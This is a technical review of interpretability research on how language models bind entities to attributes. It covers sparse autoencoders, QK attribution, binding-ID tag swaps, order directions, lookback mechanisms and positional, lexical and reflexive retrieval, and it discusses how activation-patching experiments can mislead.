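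Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this problem on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with k = 11 recovered all 50. An SAE with k = 18 mixed some features together but still learned many correctly, while with k = 5 the mixing affected every latent. Yet the SAE with k = 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Near-perfect reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents are right. They also found that the average similarity between latents was lowest when k was correct. Researchers could use that measure to choose k for the address head, and a k near two would make the test fairer.

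Dictionary size is less likely to have hurt the entity and relation scores. If there are 100 entities and ten relations, 110 latents would cover the address head, and another 100 would cover the payloads in the residual stream. A latent for each of the 1,000 joint addresses would be harder to fit, because the residual stream would then need 1,100 latents, including those for the payloads, and only 1,024 are available.

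An explicit sparsity penalty could favour such joint latents, because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* was meant to demonstrate this effect. However, one of its authors conceded in the post's discussion that the first dataset didn't show it, because its true features weren't the intended ones.

Even the ideal dictionary would leave out part of the mechanism. It would list Bob, "lives in" and London at the comma, but not that the first two serve as the address for the third. The researchers learned that from probes, patching and the query–key scores. They therefore call the result a small example of the worry about "dark matter" rather than a full case.

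The address in the toy model is already a sum, so an ordinary decoder can represent it. Changing the decoder might help with other kinds of binding. *PolySAE* uses a polynomial decoder, which can multiply latents as well as add them. Its motivating example is "Starbucks", whose meaning is not "star" plus "coffee".

### Order represented by strength

F1 scores treat a latent as either on or off, so they would miss a network that represents order by how strongly each concept is active, like the (2,1,2,1) code for coloured shapes. *Order by Scale* (2025) found such a network by training an attention-only transformer on a task with ordered pairs. The transformer represented each pair as a weighted sum whose relative weights indicate the order. With invented weights, (a, b) might become 0.7a + 0.3b, and (b, a) would become 0.3a + 0.7b. This differs from additive matrix binding, which applies a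 different matrix to each item.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of the values it copies, so the head can easily produce such a code by attending more to one item than to the other.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) trained SAEs on a model of this kind, which copies two tokens in order. In one SAE, the value of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. For 98 per cent of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling the graded latent made the model swap its two output tokens in 49.8 per cent of all cases, and in 77.8 per cent of the cases where the latent was active. Scaling has no effect on a latent at zero, so this one must have been active in about 64 per cent of cases, and the rest need another explanation.

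The experiment shows that an SAE can capture order in a latent's value. A researcher who labelled the latent from the inputs that activate it, and then recorded only whether it was active, would lose the order. Both studies used small models on restricted tasks, and *Order by Scale* left the search for this encoding in large language models to future work.

### Familiar concepts in new combinations

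A text about invented people may combine familiar names and cities in ways that were absent from the SAE's training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether SAEs still identify the right concepts when the combinations are new. They generated activations y = Az, where z lists the strengths of the concepts, most of them zero, and A projects them into fewer dimensions. They left certain combinations out of the training data. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pairs concept 1 with concept 3. A classifier trained on the SAE's coefficients then predicted whether concept 1 was strong. If concept 1 always occurred with concept 2 in training, the classifier could succeed there by relying on concept 2, but it would then fail on the new combination.

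The SAEs handled new combinations poorly, and their coefficients did not consistently improve on the raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA to show that the task was solvable. This algorithm searches for a sparse set of coefficients separately for each activation, and with the true dictionary it reached about 97 per cent accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts.

An SAE could fail because its encoder picks the wrong latents or because the latents point in the wrong directions. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This hardly helped, so the main problem was the dictionary. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and updating the dictionary did better with up to 500 concepts. It reached 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe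 on the activations. With 5,000 concepts, it also failed to learn the right directions.

Linear probes can also be unreliable when concepts far outnumber dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite bounds for a million concepts with 100 active at once. A non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, but a linear method needs around 20,000, far more than the 4,096 of a typical transformer. A model can therefore represent concepts as directions even when no linear probe can reliably recover them all.

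The evidence from real activations is more limited. In text classification with Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8 per cent, the SAE 94.6 and a probe on the raw activations 95.6. These tests didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark for natural text does.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked which concepts are present, which is a different question from how they are bound. A perfect answer is the vector z, which only lists concepts and their strengths, so an SAE could pass every one of their tests and still not show which colour goes with which shape. But an SAE that failed them would also be unable to explain an additive address, because it would have to find Bob's component alongside a relation that never appeared with Bob in training.

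### Pairs of features that explain attention

In the toy model, binding becomes visible when the query meets the keys. A method that breaks up this comparison could explain the model's choice without a joint feature. An attention score is a product of two residual-stream vectors, xᵀW_QK y, where x is at the query position, y is at the key position and W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. If an SAE writes x as a sum of fᵢdᵢ and y as a sum of gⱼdⱼ, the score becomes

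Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms for offsets and reconstruction errors

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the part in brackets depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it before running the model on any text. With a good dictionary for the toy model, the largest terms for the right comma would pair Bob with Bob and "lives in" with "lives in". If the SAE splits Bob over several partial latents, the Bob term breaks up into many small ones.

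Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this method, which they call QK attribution, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier analysis showed that the answer came from the first "Sally", but not why the model attended there. QK attribution showed that the heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had copied to the token "Sally" the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". As in the toy circuit, the model first marks the item and later uses the mark to find it, although here the mark has a meaning people can recognise. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of heads, the model completed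 the sentence with common names for aunts instead.

Models can also use pairs of features to check whether two things match. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they clash. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side, which changed the answer from yes to no. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. However, the model learned to associate bananas with yellow during training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model handles a colour that the text has just assigned.

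QK attributions explain the score at one position, but after the softmax, the attention to that position also depends on the scores at other positions. To explain why a head attended to London, a researcher also has to inspect the scores for Paris. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important negative terms. They listed entity binding among the applications they wanted to study next.

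An ordinary SAE also uses capacity on information that a given attention layer ignores. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) trained one dictionary for queries and another for keys to reproduce the attention pattern. They then learned a mask that removes pairs of latents with no effect on the pattern. The weights alone can't identify these pairs, because two latents may match strongly but never occur in the same text. In each of three layers of GPT-2 small, the mask reduced about 69 million combinations of query latent, key latent and head to between 25,000 and 51,000, and the reconstructed patterns remained accurate.

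As a check, Wynrow and Sharkey examined heads that copy a name from earlier in a sentence. The strongest pair included a key latent that responds to names. This explains why the head attends to names, but not why it favors one name over another, which requires binding. Many other pairs were hard to interpret.

The clearest results on binding in larger models come from methods in which the researcher specifies the distinction in advance. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B texts describing nine objects in nine boxes, then asked which box held a particular object. For each attention head, they averaged the products of queries with the keys of matching boxes and subtracted the same average for non-matching boxes. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys produce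 the match. Matching by the object's place in the list usually used two or three dimensions, while matching by the object itself used nine or ten.

Swapping both sets of coordinates between the correct box and another box moved most of the head's attention to the other box, while swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Some of the scores remained unexplained, and the interventions measured only the heads' attention, so they don't show whether the model's answers changed.

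*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) tested this in Gemma-9B. Shifting the query towards another box's binding ID redirected attention and switched 47 per cent of the answers. Shifting the keys as well cancelled the effect on attention and left only 12 per cent switched, close to the result for random directions. This is good evidence that the model compares the binding IDs in the query and keys, because the second shift should have increased the disruption if the intervention had merely damaged the activations.

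## Binding IDs: shared tags that link an entity to its attribute

The binding IDs in that experiment come from a mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They suggested that a language model gives each pair in a text its own tag and stores the tag twice, once with the entity and once with the attribute. The small transformer trained on made-up facts found London through an address that contained Bob and "lives in". A binding ID contains neither Bob nor "lives in", and it would be the same if the second pair in the text were a box and a key.

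For the passage about Alice and Bob, the mechanism has four steps:

1. The model assigns ID 0 to the first pair and ID 1 to the second, whatever the names and cities are.
2. The residual stream at "Alice" comes to hold both "Alice" and ID 0, and at "Bob" it holds "Bob" and ID 1.
3. The stream at "Paris" holds "Paris" and ID 0, and at "London" it holds "London" and ID 1.
4. When the question names Bob, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same ID as Bob, which is London.

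Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that the model simply adds the tag to the content:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here Γ_E(e, k) is the vector stored for entity e in pair k, f_E(e) represents the entity itself, and b_E(k) is the entity's half of the tag. The second line is the equivalent equation for attribute a. The two halves of a tag, b_E(k) and b_A(k), don't have to be similar, as long as later layers can match them. An attention head could do this, since it applies different matrices to queries and keys.

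The scheme needs only a few tags besides the content directions, and it works for pairs that never occurred in training. A plain sum is enough, as in the toy transformer, because each vector belongs to only one pair.

### Replacing and moving the stored vectors

Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their tests on LLaMA-30b, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. In their main task, the model reads a sentence like "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and another that places Bob in the capital of Thailand, then has to say which city one of them lives in. To answer, it must find the right country in the text and recall that country's capital from its weights.

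In each test, they changed the vectors at a name or a country in every layer and left the vectors at the passage's other tokens unchanged. The change could therefore affect the answer only through what the question's tokens read from the passage.

Feng and Steinhardt first tested what they call factorizability. If the vectors at "France" hold everything the model uses about the first attribute, replacing them should change only that attribute. They took the replacement from the first country in another text, such as Japan. The model then favoured Tokyo when asked about Alice and still favoured Bangkok for Bob. Japan belonged to a different person in its original text, so the link to Alice can't depend on a stored copy of her name. When they replaced the name as well, the model answered correctly about the new person. When asked about Alice, whose vectors were gone, it gave all the candidate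 answers roughly equal probability.

The other test, for position independence, checks whether the model uses token positions to match people with countries. LLaMA applies position information when a head compares queries with keys and doesn't add it to the residual stream, so the researchers could change a stored vector's apparent position without altering the vector. They moved the two names past each other in small steps until they had swapped places. If position determined the pairing, the answers should have reversed, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, with a country becoming gradually more likely as an answer the later it appeared.

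Feng and Steinhardt treated this as a bias because it favoured the later country no matter which person the question was about. They corrected for it by subtracting the median score of the countries at each place in the list. The accuracies below include this correction.

The informal argument for binding IDs combines two results. Vectors from different texts are interchangeable if they come from the same place in the list, and moving them doesn't break the link between entity and attribute. The link must therefore depend on something inside the vectors that varies with the place k and not with the content. The argument doesn't establish what this is, and the model could be storing an arbitrary mark or the place itself, such as "second".

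### Swapping only the tags

A more direct test changes the tag and leaves the content alone. Nobody can measure b_A(1) by itself. If we added some constant vector to every tag and subtracted it from every content vector, all the sums would stay the same. But the difference between two tags doesn't have this problem:

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated Δ_A(1), the difference between the two countries' tags, by averaging the vectors for the second country in a text over 500 samples and subtracting the average for the first. Because the countries vary at random, their content cancels out. Adding Δ_A(1) to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's swaps the two tags. The same procedure works for the names. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

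| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

With two people, a model that had lost track of the pairing would be right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sides brought accuracy almost back to normal, which rules out simple damage to the vectors. We'd expect this recovery if only the match between tags matters.

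The changed pairing also affected further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the question adds facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour someone likes. The larger LLaMA-65b answered 73 and 79 per cent of these questions correctly for the two people. Swapping the tags on one side reduced this to between 24 and 28 per cent, and swapping them on both sides restored it to 71 and 77 per cent. We'd expect scores about as low as those from the one-sided swaps if the model used the new pairing and made its usual number of mistakes.

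Feng and Steinhardt also tested facts with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the swaps worked almost perfectly. But one of the three parts was always the same in both sentences, so the model only had to link the other two. This doesn't show that one tag can link all three parts when they all vary.

### Which vectors can serve as tags

Random vectors don't work as tags, but weighted combinations of existing tags can. Using LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt gave both entity-attribute pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new tags made from weighted combinations of Δ(1) and Δ(2), which they had measured on texts with three pairs. The model could again tell the pairs apart if the new tags were far enough apart, even when some of the weights were negative, but accuracy stayed near 50 per cent if the tags were close together.

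The tags therefore seem to occupy a continuous region in which distance determines how easily the model can distinguish two pairs. Feng and Steinhardt guessed that attention heads compare the tags. This guess is supported by Lee and colleagues' nine-box experiments, in which heads matched boxes by order in only two or three dimensions. The number of dimensions didn't seem to depend on how many objects the texts contained. Nine tags can't all be perpendicular in so few dimensions, so some must be close to others.

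The tags also transfer between tasks. With three pairs per text, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tag differences from the capitals task, which brought accuracy down to about chance (0.33). They then added differences measured on other tasks:

| Source of the tag differences | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| All the people listed first, then all the countries | 0.87 |
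| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Shapes and their colours | 0.71 |
| People and their biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |
| Zero vectors | 0.30 |

The tags work even when a name and its country are in different clauses, with a score of 0.87. Tags from sentences about shapes and colours, with no people or places, work less well but still far better than chance. The biographies probably did worst because each is about a sentence long. The researchers changed only the first token of each biography, while the model spreads the information over many.

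Every sufficiently large model tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the interventions worked better on larger models.

### Direct binding in multiple-choice questions

Feng and Steinhardt found one task where the model doesn't use binding IDs. The prompt lists two options, for example C for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and then gives a film review. The model has to answer with the letter of the option that fits the review. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b, which had further training in following instructions.

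Researchers took two prompts that differed only in which letter went with which option, and copied vectors from one to the other. When they copied only the vectors at the ends of the lines, such as those for "ative" in "Negative" and the space after it, the model almost always answered according to the prompt the vectors came from.

Binding IDs can't explain this. "Negative" was the first option in both prompts, so its content and tag should have been the same in each, and copying them from one prompt to the other should have made no difference. The copied vectors must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. It resembles the toy transformer's method, where the comma after a fact holds both the address and the payload.

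We don't know why the model binds directly here. Attention can copy the letter forward to the option that follows it, but it could also copy a name forward to the country that follows it. The comparison is also difficult because tulu-13b might bind differently from LLaMA-30b on other tasks too.

### Is the tag just a place in the list?

Moving the names' vectors doesn't show whether the tag is simply "first" or "second". The model computed each vector from the text in its original order before the researchers moved it, so any information about that order would have moved with the vector.

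Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for this information in Llama2-7B. Each input listed seven pairs, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in that last sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the vectors were arranged along one of these directions in the order the boxes were listed.

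Moving the vector for Box Z along this direction changed the answer. In one example, where the correct answer was "coffee", one step changed the answer to "stone", the second object, and two steps changed it to "map", the third. Three steps gave "map" again, and further steps skipped the fourth object and gave the fifth, sixth and seventh. According to Dai and colleagues, such repeats and skips happen because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

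They then checked whether the direction encodes the number of tokens before the box instead of its place in the list. Adding filler words at the start of the text changes every token's position but not the order of the boxes. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. In another test, they inserted a long run of "ah, ah, ah" after the first pair. If one step along the direction meant a shift of a few tokens, it should now have selected an "ah", but it still selected the second object.

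The signal reflects the order in which the text introduces things, not the position of the tokens. It also doesn't require any relation between them. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the coffee and Box Z were in different places and no object was inside a box. The order signals of the object and the box were still strongly correlated, though slightly less than before. A model therefore needs more than a match between two tags to distinguish "the coffee is in Box Z" from "the coffee is near Box Z".

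In these experiments, "place in the list" describes the tag well. It's still possible that the model assigns arbitrary marks and happens to assign them in order. Testing this would require texts where the order doesn't predict the pairing, such as "Alice and Bob live in London and Paris, but not in that order." Alice's tag would match London's if the model uses only order, but Paris's if it assigns marks according to meaning. Neither paper reports such a test. Dai and colleagues did include texts where one box holds several objects, and objects were still closer to their own box along the order direction than to other boxes. But the objects in each box were always listed together, so objects listed later still belonged to later boxes.

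Later work kept the idea of a small space of tags but added to it. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out that the 2023 tests used only two or three pairs. They found that retrieval by order becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models also rely on the content of the items and on direct pointers. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, replaced the single order number with two, one for the entity and one for the relation, to cover texts that give several facts about each person. According to *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, binding information appears clearly in both queries and keys in Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in Llama models.

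### A direction that refers without describing

Binding IDs are vectors that the model adds to the residual stream, so they fit the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. They differ from concept directions, such as the one for "Paris", which describe something and have the same meaning wherever they occur. A binding ID only marks which entity and attribute belong together, much as the number on a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it.

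The tag-swapping experiment shows how tags differ from descriptions. When the researchers exchanged the tags on both the names and the countries, the answers stayed almost the same, because each name still had the same tag as its country. If we instead replaced "France" with "Japan" in one vector, no change to Alice's vector would make Paris the right answer again. The combinations with negative weights also show the difference, since a negative amount of "second" doesn't describe anything but works as a tag if it is far enough from the other tags.

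Labelling a tag by the inputs that activate it most is therefore difficult, but it may be possible if the order account is right. Someone might notice that Bob, London, a circle and a pear all came second in a list and label the direction "second item". That label would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the direction to decide which city is Bob's. A direction that a model used only for counting could get the same label.

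To find out what a tag does, a researcher has to test two tokens together. The researcher changes the tag at one token and checks whether the answer changes, then makes the matching change at the other token and checks whether the original answer returns.

### Whether the interventions could mislead

Most of this evidence comes from changing part of a vector and observing how the model's answer changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an intervention can appear to find a variable that the network doesn't use.

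The simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which is never active in normal operation, so the direction only appears to carry the input.

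Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". They trained a direction in the hidden neurons of one MLP so that patching it would make the model choose the wrong name. The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent, and patching all the hidden neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The same kind of removal made much less difference to a direction in the residual stream, which reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent before the removal and 127.5 per cent after it. They recommend working in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it. They also recommend checking more than the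 model's final answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test can reject good explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit does carry the input, but if we remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, the patch keeps only 20 per cent of its effect. The misleading direction keeps 40 per cent. If we rescale what remains of each direction to length one, both keep their full effect, so the test can't identify the right direction in this network with or without rescaling. Wu and colleagues also consider such findings to be facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. But a researcher who wants to know how a model normally binds Bob to London still has to rule out a pathway that only the intervention activates.

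In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe a related problem in which methods that train a direction to change the output often find one with a larger effect than replacing the whole vector. To a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has three times the effect of the whole, the rest must have about twice the effect of the whole in the opposite direction. They show that much of this excess comes from a training objective that rewards large effects.

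The binding ID experiments avoid some of these problems. Feng and Steinhardt worked in the residual stream and calculated the tag differences from averages, without training them to change the answer. It is also hard to explain how a normally inactive pathway could restore accuracy after both swaps. If each swap only pushed the model towards the other city, doing both should still have produced the wrong answer. A pathway that appeared by accident in one task would also be unlikely to give useful tags for another.

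The random vectors are a weaker control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any small set of relevant directions, so we'd expect it to have little effect. A better control would use vectors of the same length, in directions along which the stored activations vary for reasons unrelated to binding. Feng and Steinhardt also didn't compare swapping the tag with replacing the whole vector. They could have replaced the vector for France in first place with one from a text where France came second, which changes the tag naturally and keeps the country. Even then, accuracy might not show whether the tag swap had a larger effect than the full replacement, because it measures only which answer scores highest, not by how much.

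For the order direction, Dai and colleagues also avoided training on the answer, but adjusted the step size and chose the layer where the intervention worked best. Their 2024 study changed only the vectors in the final prompt, so it couldn't show how the model stores order in the text itself. In 2026, Dai and colleagues also changed the stored attributes. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, disturbing the few dimensions that encode the entity and relation numbers sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing random dimensions as a control had little or no effect.

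## How a model finds a bound item again: by position, content or pointer

A shared tag can mark London as Bob's city, but the model still has to get the word "London" from the middle of the text to the end of the question, where it produces the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed a mechanism for this, which they call a lookback:

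1. An early token carries a mark, such as "second character".
2. Attention copies the mark to a later token that holds information the model may need. There the mark serves as an address, and the information next to it is the payload.
3. Attention also copies the mark to the token where the model will need the information. This second copy is the pointer.
4. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. The two match because they come from the same mark, so the head copies the payload forward.

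Like the two halves of a binding ID, the pointer and the address don't have to be identical. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this arrangement because they process a text before any question about it appears. A model can't prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can store addresses next to information likely to be useful.

### Two lookbacks for one answer

The test stories had two characters, two containers and two drinks. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model was instructed to answer what one character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor saw it filled. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 pairs of stories in each.

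Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model gives each character, container and drink an order mark, like the order signal that Dai and colleagues had found. It then answers a question about Carla's cup with two lookbacks:

| | Address, stored at "coffee" | Pointer, at the end of the question | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | "second character" and "second container" | "second character" and "second container" | "second drink" |
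| Answer lookback | "second drink" | "second drink" | the word "coffee" |

So the model first retrieves a mark and then the word. To test this, the researchers used another story with new drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They took the vector at the final colon of this story's prompt and inserted it into the model's run on the original story, where the correct answer was "coffee".

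Inserting the vector at layers 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories and doesn't appear in the story that supplied the vector. The vector must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the story that received the vector. From layer 56 on, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the word itself.

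Another experiment tested the address. The researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences, then replaced the vector at each drink in the original story with the vector at the same word in the reversed version. This changed only the words' marks. When the researchers did this at layers 33 to 38, the model switched its answer to the other drink.

Changing the marks at the characters and containers also had this effect at layers 20 to 34, but only if the researchers kept the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new marks spread to both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. Feng and Steinhardt got a similar result when they swapped the binding IDs of both the names and the countries.

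Prakash and colleagues also looked for the specific directions that carry each mark by training a mask to produce the predicted answer. This training can find misleading directions, but the main results don't depend on it, because replacing whole vectors worked at the same layers. Replacing whole vectors also gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

The directions that encode the marks may not generalize. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B seemed to use the answer lookback at nearly the same layers, but these directions differed significantly. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs, by contrast, transferred fairly well between simple tasks.

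### What a character has seen

Some of the stories add "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should then know what is in Carla's cup, while Carla still shouldn't know what is in Bob's bottle. Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model handles this with a third lookback, in which it assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer.

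They tested this with pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could see the other, and checked whether patching changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only patching both places together worked. This is what we'd expect if the lookback happens in those layers, because one patch alone changes only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match.

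It's less clear what the payload is. When the researchers blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the results suggested that the visibility sentence fetches the order mark of the character being watched. But two-character stories aren't enough to confirm this, and none of the researchers' three models could reliably answer the visibility questions in stories with three characters.

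These experiments are better evidence about binding than about how models reason about beliefs in general. If neither character sees the other, asking what Bob believes the bottle contains amounts to asking whether Bob and the bottle are paired and, if so, with which drink.

### Place, content or a pointer to the answer

Order marks are only one kind of mark that a lookback could use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three, using lists like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea." If the question is "What does Tim love?", the last token of the prompt could carry any of these:

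- **Positional mechanism:** the place of Tim's group in the list. The model retrieves the item in fourth place.
- **Lexical mechanism:** the name "Tim". The model retrieves the item that has "Tim" stored next to it.
- **Reflexive mechanism:** a pointer to the item "tea" itself. The model follows the pointer to "tea" and copies the word.

The reflexive mechanism sounds circular, since the model seems to need the answer in order to find it. It makes more sense for a question like "Who loves tea?" The lexical mechanism would need "tea" to be stored next to "Tim". But "Tim" comes first in the text, and attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. The reflexive mechanism gets around this as follows:

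1. The token "Tim" has a mark of its own, and attention copies it forward to "tea".
2. When "tea" appears again in the question, attention finds the earlier "tea" and picks up the mark.
3. The mark moves to the last token, where it serves as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the mark at "Tim", and an attention head copies the name.

The direction of attention rules out the lexical mechanism for such questions, but the model still doesn't have to use a pointer. It could rely on position, or it could copy the word "Tim" to the "tea" token and pass it on. Feng and Steinhardt found this kind of direct copying in multiple-choice questions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore had to show that the model carries a pointer and not the answer.

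### Making the three disagree

In ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same item. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each text with a counterfactual text, in which the same words are arranged differently:

| Place | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
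| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the counterfactual text, saved the vector at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the original text. Each mechanism now predicts a different answer:

- **Jam** if the vector carries a place. Ann is second in the counterfactual text, and the second item in the original is jam.
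- **Ale** if it carries the name "Ann", because Ann loves ale in the original.
- **Pie** if it carries a pointer to "pie", which also occurs in the original.

If the vector has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

"Pie" is the ambiguous outcome, because the vector might already contain the word. The researchers checked this in Gemma-2-2B by replacing "pie" in the counterfactual text with "cod". The model would then output "cod" if the vector contained the answer, but not if it contained a pointer, because the original text has no "cod" to point to. At the layer used in the main experiments, the model did not output "cod". It did one layer later, which rules out the possibility that the model simply doesn't output words missing from the text.

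Blocking attention provided evidence for the second step of the reflexive mechanism. For questions whose answer comes first in its group, the researchers stopped the queried word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent when they did this in layers 8 to 12. For questions where the lexical mechanism is available, accuracy was still 90 per cent when the queried word couldn't attend to any listed item in any layer, because the lexical mechanism needs only the word itself and doesn't have to fetch a mark from the text first, as the reflexive mechanism does.

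### Lists of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They devised ten tasks using texts about topics such as objects in boxes, musicians and their instruments, and laboratory experiments. They ran all nine models on two of the tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten.

With 20 groups in the text, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when the inserted vector pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from groups close to the one the vector pointed to, so the model seems to represent positions in the middle only roughly.

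The model relies more on the other two mechanisms there. Which one matters more depends on where the requested item is in its group. The reflexive mechanism dominates if the item comes first, as with "Who loves tea?", and the lexical mechanism dominates if it comes last. If the item is in the middle of a group of three, the model uses both.

The 20 per cent figure describes what happens when an intervention makes the mechanisms compete, so it doesn't mean that models get the other 80 per cent of questions wrong. When the researchers made position and one of the other two mechanisms indicate the same item, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that item. When they removed the item that the lexical or reflexive mechanism would have found, the model used position, and its answers scattered around the indicated place. In normal use, then, models probably combine an approximate position with an exact match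 on content or a pointer.

### The combined causal model

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote down a simple model of how the three signals combine. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The score of the item in group i is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] · 1(i = i_R)

The first term is a bell curve centred on position i_P, so it also adds to the scores of nearby groups. Its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group, with weights that can differ for each position in the list.

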